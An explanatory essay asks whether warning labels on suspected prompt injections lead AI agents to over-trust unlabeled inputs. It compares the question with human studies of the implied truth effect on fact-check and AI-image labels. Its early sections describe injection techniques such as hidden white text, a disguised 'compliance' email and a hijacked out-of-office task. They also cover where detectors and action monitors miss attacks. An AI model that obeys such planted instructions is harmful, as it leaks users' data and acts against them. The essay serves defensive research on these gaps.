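# Whether labeling some inputs as suspicious makes AI agents over-trust the unlabeled rest

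## What are prompt injections, and how do systems label suspicious text?

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the system follows them. The usual targets are agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools (such as a search engine, a mailbox, or a command line) and reading the results. Developers have responded with training, limits on what agents may do, and detectors that scan incoming text. In some systems, the detector adds a warning to any item it flags, and the agent continues working with all of its input, including the flagged item.

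Labeling one email as suspicious might make a language model trust the next, unlabeled email more. In experiments on people, warnings on some false headlines made the headlines without warnings seem more accurate, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether this happens in agents, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### One stream of text

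Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe an agent as a loop. The user writes a prompt. The model chooses an action, usually a tool call, the tool returns an observation, and the model chooses its next action in the light of everything so far. In their notation the action at step t is a draw from

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

where f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Tr is the record of earlier actions and observations, and M is memory kept from earlier sessions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who let the company's Claude models operate a desktop, covers the same loop from the engineering side. Claude never touches the desktop itself. It requests a click or a screenshot, the developer's program carries out the request and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until Claude stops asking for tools.

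A language model receives all its input, including the user's request and a stranger's email, as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to hide database commands in ordinary input fields, and engineers stopped them with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and data. It predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and the NCSC concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix as complete as the one for databases.

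Training helps, since a model can learn to give tool results less authority than the user's instructions. But in the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that current models separate instructions from data imperfectly. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

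Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize five unread emails:

1. A colleague moves Thursday's meeting to three o'clock.
2. A supplier asks about an order. In white text on a white background, the message also tells the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address.
3. A trade newsletter.
4. A follow-up about the hiring of a new employee.
5. The phone bill, as a scanned image.

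The trick in email 2 comes from an example in Anthropic's description of its browser agent's defenses. The user cannot see the white text, but when the agent fetches all five messages, the hidden sentence enters its context with the rest. Shi and colleagues write this step as y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv)), where the model M produces its output y from a single prompt containing the user's request, some private data and the attacker's text. The attack succeeds if y contains the tool call the attacker wanted, which here forwards confidential mail. The attacker does not know the private data or control the user's request, so the planted text has to work across many inboxes and requests. Shi and colleagues call this attack indirect because the user is innocent, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types the malicious text. From here on, "prompt injection" means the indirect kind.

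Such attacks can do more than spoil a summary. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which an automated attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

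### Three kinds of label

A system can attach quite different labels to those five emails, and a blank space means something different under each scheme.

| Email | Channel marking | Suspicion flags | Verification labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Meeting moved | "Untrusted: inbound email" | no label | "Checked" |
| 2. Supplier, with hidden instruction | "Untrusted: inbound email" | "Possible injection" | no label |
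| 3. Newsletter | "Untrusted: inbound email" | no label | "Checked" |
| 4. Hiring follow-up | "Untrusted: inbound email" | no label | "Checked" |
| 5. Phone bill, unreadable to the scanner | "Untrusted: inbound email" | no label | no label |

Channel marking puts the same mark on everything from an untrusted source, whatever the text says. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers, recommends a version of this. It advises developers to deliver third-party text only inside tool results, which Claude has learned to treat skeptically, and to state where the text came from. It also advises them to wrap the text in JSON, a data format with strict rules for quotation marks, so that an attacker cannot close a quotation and pass off the next words as the developer's. Finally, it recommends a standing instruction that such text never overrides the user's request.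 Under this scheme, a missing mark means that the text came from the user or the developer. All five emails carry the mark, so it gives the model no reason to prefer one to another.

A suspicion flag is a warning on a particular item that a detector or a reviewer judged suspicious. A missing flag is harder to interpret here. The detector scanned email 1 and found nothing, but it could not scan email 5 at all. An email would also have no flag if the detector had scanned it and missed an injection. All three cases look the same to the model unless someone has told it how the detector works.

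Verification labels work the opposite way, marking items that passed a check. An unlabeled item either failed the check or never had one, so emails 2 and 5 are both unlabeled and both call for care. The risk is that a model will trust a labeled item beyond what the check covered. For example, OpenAI runs a safety check on links that its agents open, but says the check guarantees only that the address will not quietly leak the user's data. The page behind the link, the company adds, may still be untrustworthy or contain harmful instructions. Labeling such a link "checked" could lead a model to trust the page as well as the address.

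### What happens when a detector fires

Suppose the detector catches email 2. The system can block the whole task, so the user gets no summary. It can delete email 2 and let the agent summarize the other four. It can leave all five emails in place and warn the model with a note beside email 2. Or it can stop and ask the user how to proceed.

Deleting suspicious text can also remove information the user needs. Email 2 contains a real question from a supplier, which would disappear from the summary along with the attack. Detectors also can't easily tell an attack from a legitimate request by its wording. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a certain file, which is routine cleanup or sabotage depending on who issued it and what the user wanted. The problem is worse for coding agents, because they need some of the instructions they find. Mavali, Pape and colleagues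 (2026), in *No More, No Less*, took 89 command-line tasks, removed a necessary detail from the user's request, and put it somewhere the agent would come across it, such as a file, next to an unrelated instruction. When agents saw these texts, GPT-5.5 used the needed detail 85% of the time but left the unrelated instruction alone only 27% of the time; for Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 77% and 94%. The team then tested six defenses against prompt injection. Those that stopped agents from acting on the unrelated instruction mostly stopped them from using the needed detail too.

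So there is a decent argument for warning the model and leaving the text where it is. But this option also raises the worry about unflagged text most plainly, because the model sees a warning about some text alongside other text with no warning. If the system blocks the task, the model has nothing to act on. If the system deletes email 2, the other four emails are still unflagged, but the model has no flag to contrast them with unless the system leaves a notice such as "one message removed". Asking the user falls somewhere in between, because if the user tells the agent to go on and the pause stays in the agent's record of the task, the model again sees both a flag and unflagged emails.

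### What deployed agents do

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini, its assistant, removes malicious content. Gemini gives no response if every file or email contains malicious instructions, a filtered response if some do, and an unchanged response if none do. Google's help page for workplace administrators gives an example close to the one used here. When one of several emails contains a malicious prompt, Gemini leaves that email out of its summary and shows the user the notice "Some content was excluded for security reasons." Gemini also gets reminders, placed around the content, to stick to the user's task. These work like channel marking, since they do not depend on any one email looking suspicious. However, users who see the notice about excluded content may well trust the rest of the summary more.

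Google's browser agent blocks later. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that checks every page while the planning model is working and prevents actions based on content it has flagged. The planning model may therefore have read a bad page before the classifier flags it. Separately, the agent asks the user before it completes a purchase or sends a message. Parker concedes that the classifier cannot flag everything that might influence the model.

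OpenAI also uses automated blocking and asks users for confirmation. *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) mentions automated monitors that identify and block attacks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists monitors and filters but doesn't explain what the model sees when one is triggered. This matters because a filter that silently drops text leaves the model in a different position from one that leaves a warning. The card also lists pauses that depend on what the agent is about to do or where it is. The agent asks before it sends an email, and on a sensitive site it stops when the user looks away. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI adds a check on outgoing data. If the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, the system either shows the user the data and asks before sending it, or blocks the transfer and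 tells the agent to find another way.

Of the AI labs, Anthropic most clearly warns its model about suspicious text. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that lets the company's coding agent work without asking permission at each step. A detector scans files, web pages, command output and responses from external tools before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the system adds a warning and still passes the result along. Results that aren't flagged arrive without a warning. Similarly, when the agent hands part of its work to a second agent and a classifier flags what the second agent did, the system puts a warning before the second agent's results instead of discarding them. According to the security firm Security Arsenal, auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

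Auto mode has a second layer, which checks actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the tool results, so a label on a web page cannot affect it directly. If the agent trusted a bad page too much, this layer might still stop the resulting command. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

Anthropic responds to possible injections differently in other settings. In computer use, a flag steers Claude to check whether an instruction came from the user. In its Chrome extension, Anthropic blocks an action or pauses it for approval when a classifier flags a risk. Its developer guide recommends withholding a tool result unless a small screening model finds no injection. The guide doesn't describe any label for results that pass.

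These documents show that widely used agents can encounter flagged and unflagged text together, but not that the flags change how an agent treats the unflagged text. Anthropic reports that its improved browser safeguards cut the attack success rate (the share of injections that get the agent to do what the attacker wanted) from 8.0% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. This large drop suggests that the safeguards did not do more harm than good in that test. But the rate combines all attacks, so it could have fallen even if injections the classifiers missed became somewhat more effective beside flagged ones.

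### Email 2 and email 4

Suppose email 4, the hiring follow-up, contains a second attack, a planted instruction written as ordinary office business. OpenAI reproduces a real email of this type, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It followed up on materials the reader had supposedly flagged in a meeting the week before, listed action items, claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authorization, and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says classifiers placed between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch attacks this well developed.

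The detector now flags the white text in email 2 but misses email 4. This is partial flagging, where only some of the harmful items carry a warning. Does the flag on email 2 change how the agent treats email 4?

Measuring how the warning on email 2 affects the agent's response to email 4 takes two sets of runs with the same five emails, request and model. Email 2 carries its warning in one set but not in the other. The share of runs in which the agent obeys email 4 is q₁ with the warning and q₀ without it. Even if the warning always stops the agent from obeying email 2, it may make q₁ higher or lower than q₀, because each of the model's actions depends on its whole context, including the warning.

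If q₁ is higher than q₀, the agent has become more trusting of email 4, as people did with headlines. It might have learned from human writing that a reviewer who objects to one item has accepted the others. Some of that extra trust may be justified, because when a good detector leaves an email unlabeled, that is some evidence that the email is safe. Over-trust is only the trust beyond what that evidence justifies.

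If the two shares are equal, the flag has not changed how the agent treats unflagged emails. The agent may be judging each email by its own content, or its training to distrust all tool results may outweigh any effect of the label.

q₁ could also be lower. A caught attack is evidence that somebody is targeting this inbox, which gives the agent a reason to look harder at the other four emails. The wording of the warning could also lower q₁. In auto mode, the warning includes instructions to treat the flagged content as suspect and to return to what the user asked for. An agent that followed the second instruction would have no reason to send anyone an employee's address.

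## What did the fact-check experiments find about headlines without warnings?

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies of people that make a comparison like the one between q₁ and q₀. American participants saw a mix of true and false news headlines. One group saw warnings on some of the false headlines, and another group saw no warnings. The two studies used different labels and asked different questions, but in both, the warnings led participants to judge the headlines without warnings more favorably, including the false ones. The studies bear on agents only by analogy, but they measured the same kind of difference that matters for email 4, and the second study gives some evidence about why it arises.

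The first study copied a label that Facebook introduced after the 2016 presidential election. The label showed an exclamation mark in a red box next to the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Making up a story takes much less work than checking one, so fact-checkers could only reach a fraction of the false stories in circulation. According to a leaked Facebook email from 2017, the company also needed more than three days to label a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. So readers couldn't know whether a fact-checker had approved an unlabeled story or had never looked at it. Pennycook and colleagues suspected that some readers would assume it had been approved.

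### Study 1: "disputed" tags and perceived accuracy

In July and August 2017, the team recruited 5,271 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant saw 24 headlines laid out like Facebook posts, with a picture, an opening sentence and a source. Twelve were true stories from mainstream news outlets, and twelve were fabrications that the fact-checking website Snopes had debunked, such as a report that Hillary Clinton had filed for divorce. Half of the headlines favored Democrats and half favored Republicans.

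The control group saw all 24 headlines without tags, while the warning group saw a "disputed" tag on only six of the twelve false headlines. Some false headlines are more believable than others, so the researchers split them into two sets of six and tagged one set for some of the warning group and the other set for the rest. Each false headline therefore appeared with a tag for some people in the warning group, without a tag but alongside tagged headlines for others, and in a list with no tags for the control group.

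Participants rated each headline on a four-point scale from "not at all accurate" to "very accurate", which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The average ratings were:

| Headlines | Control group | Warning group |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a tag | – | 0.187 |
| False, without a tag | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| True, without a tag | 0.530 | 0.542 |

The fall from 0.220 to 0.187 is the warning effect: people believed a headline less when it carried a tag. The rise from 0.220 to 0.229 is the implied truth effect, and it is tiny. One step on the four-point scale is worth 0.333, so a rise of 0.009 is equivalent to about one rating in 37 moving up a single step, say from "not at all accurate" to "not very accurate". The warning effect is equivalent to about one rating in ten moving down a step.

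A regression pooling true and false headlines estimated the implied truth effect at 0.011 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018), about a third of the warning effect of 0.032. The study had more than 126,000 ratings, enough to detect an effect this small. The implied truth effect did not differ significantly between true and false untagged headlines.

Pennycook and colleagues think both effects were small because the tag was easy to overlook. Many participants may not have noticed it or known what it meant, and participants' comments about the tag fit this explanation. The opening instructions described the two rating questions but not the tag, so participants had to work out its meaning themselves.

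Pennycook and colleagues posted a first draft in September 2017, and some early news coverage emphasized political differences in the effect more than the published paper supports. WSHU (2017), a public radio station, reported that Trump supporters and young people were especially likely to believe untagged stories. David Rand, one of the researchers, told the station that someone who distrusts fact-checkers might see an outlandish story without a tag and conclude that "even these biased fact checkers seem to think this one's okay". This could plausibly explain why people who don't trust the labeler would believe an untagged story. But in the published analysis, the effect did not differ significantly between people who preferred Trump and people who preferred Clinton.

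Facebook dropped the tag that December for a different reason. Lyons (2017), in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, wrote for the company that a strong image such as a red flag might entrench the beliefs it was meant to correct. She added that showing related articles beside a false story led to fewer shares than the tag did. Study 1 did not support the worry about entrenched beliefs. The tag lowered belief in the headlines that carried it, and lowered it about twice as much when a headline suited the participant's politics. The unwanted effect was on headlines without a tag, and Lyons does not discuss it in the announcement.

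### Study 2: "FALSE" stamps and sharing

The second study, in February 2019, used a much more noticeable label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. This time, participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline if they saw it on Facebook. The team recruited 2,991 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded those who had no social media account or would never share political content, because warnings could hardly change what they share. That left 1,568 participants.

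This time the researchers explained the labels in advance. They told all participants that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and described how Snopes works. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, reprint part of these instructions, which present Snopes as the oldest and largest fact-checking site online. Participants then saw 32 headlines, half of them false, under one of three arrangements:

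- The control group saw no labels, and knew that there would be none.
- The warning group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the 16 false headlines. The researchers told this group that a headline without a stamp was one that Snopes either had not checked or had found to be true.
- A third group saw the same number of "FALSE" stamps, plus "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true headlines. These participants knew that a headline without a stamp was one that Snopes had not checked.

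The percentages of headlines that participants would consider sharing were:

| Headlines | Control | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, willingness to share a stamped headline fell by 13.7 percentage points compared with the control group. Willingness to share a false headline without a stamp rose by 6.4 points, almost half as much. (The published ratio is again about a third, because the regression behind it averages over true and false headlines and works with odds instead of percentages.)

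The warnings still reduced people's willingness to share false headlines overall. Because three-quarters of the false headlines had a stamp, the group's willingness to share averaged about 21% across false headlines with and without stamps, compared with 29.8% in the control group. Pennycook and colleagues caution that warnings could have the opposite overall effect if fact-checkers caught less than about a third of false headlines.

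The stamps also seem to have made participants slightly worse at telling true unstamped headlines from false ones. True headlines without a stamp gained 3.6 points, but their lead over unstamped false ones shrank from 11.1 points to 8.3. If agents behaved this way, a flag on email 2 would help the attack in email 4 more than it would help the newsletter. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence for the implied truth effect (p = 0.038, against p = 0.001), and Study 1 found no such difference.

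Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect. Willingness to share unstamped false headlines dropped to 26.9%, lower than in both the control group and the warning group. "FALSE" stamps remained about as effective as before. But willingness to share unstamped true headlines also fell, to 35.2%, as participants became more wary of everything Snopes had not checked.

### What participants took a missing label to mean

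Warnings on some headlines could make the headlines without them seem more credible for at least two reasons. Participants may infer that someone has checked for false stories, so a story without a warning has probably passed. The effect may also be simple contrast, in which any headline looks more credible next to one stamped "FALSE" in red, whatever the participant thinks about fact-checkers.

The two explanations matter for agents because they call for different remedies. If the inference causes the over-trust, a developer could tell the model what a missing flag means, but that might do little against a contrast effect.

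Study 2's third group helps to separate them. It saw as many "FALSE" stamps as the warning group, so the contrast with those stamps was the same, but its willingness to share unstamped false headlines was 9.3 points lower. The difference was that a missing stamp in the warning group could mean Snopes had found the story true, whereas in the third group such a story would have carried a "TRUE" stamp.

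Participants' own accounts are consistent with this result. After the sharing task, the researchers asked both groups what they had thought about headlines without a stamp. In the warning group, 38.3% answered that someone had checked and verified them, compared with 16.0% in the group that saw "TRUE" stamps. In Study 1, where the tags were fainter and came without an explanation, 21.5% of those asked gave this answer.

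A "TRUE" stamp raised willingness to share a true headline by 5.1 percentage points over the control group. This effect did not differ significantly from the boost that unstamped headlines got in the warning group, where other headlines were stamped "FALSE".

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because participants reported their thinking after the task, and people aren't always right about why they did something. The percentages also don't show that the people who took the lack of a warning as approval were the same people who shared more. And 16.0% of the third group chose an answer that their instructions had ruled out, so some of the 38.3% in the warning group were probably careless too. The 22-point gap between these groups is more informative than either percentage alone.

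Contrast may also have played some part. Pennycook and colleagues used a mathematical model of a reader who reasons correctly from labels to predict that "TRUE" stamps would bring unstamped headlines back to the control group's level, but the headlines fell below it. The researchers take this as a sign that people weigh more than accuracy when they decide what to share, such as what their friends will think of them. An unstamped headline could also look worse beside one stamped "TRUE", just as it might look better beside one stamped "FALSE". But the self-reports are hard to explain by contrast alone, and I expect most of the effect comes from the inference.

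### Was the extra trust a mistake?

Participants in the warning group had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. They knew that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, or 24 of the 32 on their list. Twelve of those carried a "FALSE" stamp, so the other 12 must have passed, which made up most of the 20 unstamped headlines. The unstamped headlines were also more likely to be true, since 16 of the 20 were, compared with half of the headlines on the control group's list.

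Rand similarly calls the inference "actually perfectly rational" in MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, since readers cannot tell verified stories from unchecked ones. The two studies therefore show an implied truth effect but not over-trust. Participants' extra trust in the four unstamped fabrications was misplaced, but it could still have been reasonable. To show over-trust, researchers would have to estimate how much a missing warning should change readers' beliefs and compare that with how much it did.

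Study 2 shows that verification labels can stop people from taking a missing label as a sign of approval, but this result should be applied to agents with care because the study did not test what happens when an item is wrongly labeled as verified. Every headline that Snopes stamped "TRUE" was true, and according to the instructions, nobody had checked the false headlines that had no stamp. An injection detector, however, may scan all five emails and miss the attack in email 4, and a system that labels whatever passes would then mark that email "checked".

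### How much weight the studies can bear

The sharing decisions in Study 2 were hypothetical. Mosleh and colleagues examined whether such answers reflect real behavior, using Study 2's control group and participants from another experiment. Across 67 political news items, those that more participants said they would share had also spread more widely on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.44. This is encouraging, but none of these participants had seen labels, and the researchers caution that something that changes survey answers may not change what people do on Twitter.

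Critics have also questioned the use of paid online workers. In Science News Explores' *Warnings may help flag fake news, but they also backfire*, which covered the 2017 draft, the journalism teacher Charles Seife objected that researchers can't know whether these workers take a survey seriously. Rand replied that people on Mechanical Turk spend a lot of time online and may not differ much from heavy Facebook users. Careless answers are probably not the main problem, because they would tend to obscure a difference between randomly assigned groups, not create one. Seife also objected that people who know they are in a study may expect fake headlines. This seems more serious, because it could make them pay more attention to labels, and to missing labels, than they would while scrolling through Facebook.

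Participants also judged headlines without seeing the articles. An agent usually reads the whole email or web page, so it can judge the content as well as whether a label is present. That could reduce the implied truth effect, although a well-written attack would also have more text in which to persuade the agent.

In Study 1, the researchers departed from their preregistered analysis, which they had filed in advance so that they could not pick a method after seeing the results. They had planned to average each participant's ratings for each type of headline and compare the groups' averages. They later learned that this approach can introduce bias, so they switched to a regression on individual ratings that accounts for similarities among ratings of the same headline or by the same person. The change is not much of a worry, because the original analysis gave qualitatively the same results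 and the team preregistered the new approach for Study 2.

A bigger difficulty is that the studies measured different things. Study 1 included a question about sharing, but it came straight after the accuracy question, which may have distorted the answers, and the effects on sharing were too small to be statistically significant. The evidence on sharing therefore comes from Study 2 alone. No one can tell why the effect was so much larger in Study 2, because the stamp, the explanation, the question and the selection of participants all changed at once. Later experiments have had mixed results. For example, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that "false" labels had no significant effect on unlabeled true headlines.

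Every false headline in both studies was an outright fabrication, so neither study tested the kind of falsehood that might benefit most from warnings on other headlines. A lot of misleading news puts a heavy slant on real events or strings true facts together into a conspiracy theory. Fact-checkers rarely tag such stories, and Pennycook and colleagues suggest that warnings on blatant fakes could make these untagged stories more believable. The attack in email 4, which passes for ordinary office business, is closer to these stories than to the fabrications.

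## Has the effect held up in later studies of people?

The effect has mostly held up, though it is small and some experiments didn't find it. Later researchers have mainly tested labels on AI-made images instead of fact-checks on headlines. In the two experiments with comparable figures, labeling some items raised ratings of the others by 1 or 2 percent of the rating scale, and in one the rise wasn't statistically significant. Another team found almost no overall change, apparently because labels made people both more trusting and more suspicious of unlabeled images.

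Researchers largely agree that warnings work on the items that carry them. Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread, though how much depends on the label's design and the content. Rand also worked on the original implied truth studies. The results are much less settled for items without labels.

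### A null result for fact-check tags

Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020, *Real Solutions for Fake News*) ran their experiment in May 2017, two months before Pennycook and colleagues began theirs. They planned it without having seen that work, so it is an independent test of the same idea. They recruited 2,994 Americans through Mechanical Turk and showed most of them nine political headlines, six false and three true. In some groups, four of the six false headlines carried a tag, either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact". Participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 to 4.

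The tags reduced belief in the headlines that carried them. When there was no warning, 29% of participants judged a false headline somewhat or very accurate. That fell to 19% with a "disputed" tag and 16% with a "rated false" tag.

Untagged false headlines were rated 0.02 points higher on average when other headlines had "disputed" tags and 0.04 points higher when the others had "rated false" tags. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence intervals (−0.07 to 0.11 and −0.05 to 0.16) both include the effect found in the original tag study, about 0.03 points on this scale. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the precision to detect an effect that small. Each participant saw only two untagged false headlines, and the analysis dropped any that appeared before the first tag.

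This is decent evidence against a large implied truth effect, at least for ratings of accuracy, since even the top of the wider interval is only about 5% of the scale. It isn't much evidence against a smaller effect.

### Labels on AI-made images

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect* (2026), tested for the effect with pictures. In April 2025, they showed twelve Instagram-style posts to 877 Instagram users in Germany. Six posts contained real news photographs, and six contained images made or altered with AI, such as one of Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in a boxing ring. The control group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, picked at random. The label read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers scored their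 answers from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

Each label lowered the scores of the images that carried it by about 0.09, or roughly 0.27 standard deviations. Once participants had seen a label, they scored unlabeled images 0.019 higher (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031, p = 0.013). That is 0.057 standard deviations (0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth of the effect on labeled images.

The researchers based their sample size on an assumed difference of 15 percentage points, about eight times the rise they found, which was 0.019 (1.9 percentage points). When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant results tend to overestimate it, so the true rise could well be smaller.

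It is also unclear whether the labels made people believe more fakes. Belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs, which was statistically significant, and by 0.011 for unlabeled AI images, which was not. The difference between the two wasn't significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say the study is too small to settle the matter. The distinction is important because the worry about email 4 is about fakes, and extra belief in a real photograph does no harm.

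Would labels like these do more harm than good? Suppose that a label lowers belief in a fake by W, that it raises belief in each unlabeled fake by S, and that a platform labels a share c of all fakes. Average belief in fakes then changes by

(1 − c)S − cW

which is a reduction whenever c is greater than S / (S + W). With S = 0.019 and W = 0.092, the threshold is about 17%. The original sharing study put it at about a third. This calculation is rough, because S may itself depend on how many fakes the platform labels, and the 0.019 comes mostly from real photographs.

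Pawelczyk and colleagues argue against judging the side effect only by its size relative to the benefit, because no platform will label everything and a small rise in belief across a very large number of unlabeled fakes could still matter. The average is even less reassuring for an agent, because an attacker who can get injections past the detector gains S every time and isn't hurt by warnings on other people's attacks.

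*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two much larger survey experiments, in which a total of 11,044 respondents evaluated political news posts. The researchers distinguished between whether respondents thought an image was authentic and whether they believed the accompanying claim. When only some content was labeled, respondents rated the unlabeled content as more authentic. The abstract gives no figure for this increase and reports no matching increase in belief in the unlabeled claims. Labeling an AI-made image lowered its perceived authenticity and also made respondents less willing to believe or share the post, even when the post's claim was true.

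### Labels that carry no information about truth

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on belief. In the study, 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union saw 24 social media posts, six for each combination of image (AI-made or human-made) and claim (true or false). The control group saw no labels. The second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on all twelve AI images. The third group also saw twelve labels, but four were wrongly placed on human-made images, which left four AI images unlabeled. For each post, participants said whether they believed the claim.

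Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, although the researchers had hoped it might prompt them to think harder about every post. Compared with the control group, people who saw labels rejected more of the false claims with AI images. But they also rejected more of the true claims with AI images, and believed more of the false claims with human-made images (p = 0.002). Their judgments of true claims with human-made images did not change measurably.

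Overall, the labels made participants slightly worse at telling true from false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this with a statistic from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of true claims that a participant believed, F is the share of false claims that the participant believed, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who cannot tell true claims from false ones scores zero. The control group averaged 0.47, and the groups with labels averaged 0.41 (p = 0.046).

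This result comes closer to over-trust than those of the original studies, where a headline without a warning was more likely to be true. Half of the labeled posts and half of the unlabeled posts in this study made true claims, so a missing label was no evidence about the claim. The mistake is still understandable. The instructions described the task as identifying false claims and then mentioned a system for labeling AI images, so participants may have assumed that the platform was labeling falsehoods. Outside the experiment, realistic AI images might also accompany false claims more often than true ones.

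A second explanation, from Höltervennhoff and colleagues, is that labels distract people. People with limited attention may start watching for AI fakes and stop worrying about ordinary photographs with misleading captions. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but an agent could plausibly make either mistake. If a detector finds white text in email 2, the agent might conclude that email 4 has passed a general fraud check, or it might start looking for hidden text, which email 4 doesn't contain.

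People relied on the labels even when they doubted them. In the group that saw only correct labels, 67% said afterwards that they had noticed AI images without a label, though there were none. The question may have suggested that answer, but people who know the labels are incomplete will probably still draw conclusions from a missing one.

An earlier experiment on AI labels for headlines found no such spillover, which is a reason for caution. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that labels may work differently for images and text. If so, the experiment on headlines may be the better guide to agents, which work largely with text.

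### Trust and suspicion at the same time

A null result can also hide two effects that cancel each other out. *It Works When It Works*, by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), reports online experiments with AI labels on political images. The labels convinced people that AI had helped make an image, whether or not it had, but did not change how truthful people found the images. Overall, the labels also hardly changed whether people thought a human had made the unlabeled AI images they saw afterward.

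The researchers attribute this near-zero total to two opposing effects. Seeing labels led people to infer that an unlabeled image was authentic, but it also made them more skeptical in general. Separating such effects usually requires stronger assumptions than measuring the total, because skepticism may be correlated with other influences on people's judgments. But the explanation is plausible and would help explain the mixed results elsewhere. It also means an experiment on agents could find no difference between q₁ and q₀ even if a flag changed how the agent interpreted the other emails.

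The table below sets the studies side by side, with rating scales converted to run from 0 to 1.

| Study | Participants | Items with labels | Change for unlabeled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton and colleagues | 2,994 Americans | 4 of 6 false headlines (9 headlines in all) | Accuracy of false headlines: +0.007 ("disputed") and +0.013 ("rated false"), neither significant |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 877 Instagram users in Germany | 3 of 6 AI images (12 posts in all) | Belief that the event happened: +0.019, significant; +0.011 for AI images alone, not significant |
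| *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* | 11,044 respondents in two experiments | Some of the AI-made content | Perceived authenticity rose |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU | 12 of 24 posts | Belief in false claims with human-made images rose; no change for true claims |
| *It Works When It Works* | Online participants | AI images shown earlier | Perceived human origin: close to zero |

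On the same scale, the original study of "disputed" tags found a rise of 0.011, which is similar to the first two rows. The second original study found a much larger effect, 6.4 percentage points, but on willingness to share. None of the spillovers in the table concerns sharing, so we can't tell from them whether that result would hold up.

### Warnings that lower trust in everything

A general warning, which does not single out any item, tends to make people trust unlabeled items less. Clayton and colleagues also tested such a warning by having some participants read advice on identifying false information before they saw the headlines. The advice was modeled on a message Facebook had shown at the top of its News Feed. When no headlines were tagged, it lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and ratings of true headlines by 0.12 points, so people became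 more doubtful but no better at telling the two apart.

Psychologists who study memory call a related problem the tainted truth effect. People who hear that an account contained errors may also reject accurate details from it.

Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, explain such results with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. This assumption usually serves them well, since by some estimates less than 1% of the information that reaches people is false or misleading. A warning about misinformation can make people suspicious of everything, including the accurate majority. The researchers showed 1,105 Americans such warnings, some of which added that most information is reliable. They found no overall effect on people's ability to tell true statements from false ones. In some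 cases the warnings lowered ratings of accurate statements, and people's responses depended heavily on their existing trust in the media.

Labeling a single item doesn't necessarily cause such broad suspicion. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. A note saying that ChatGPT had produced the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but didn't make readers more concerned about online misinformation in general. Each participant read only one article, so the study doesn't show how the note would have affected readers' trust in an unlabeled article beside it.

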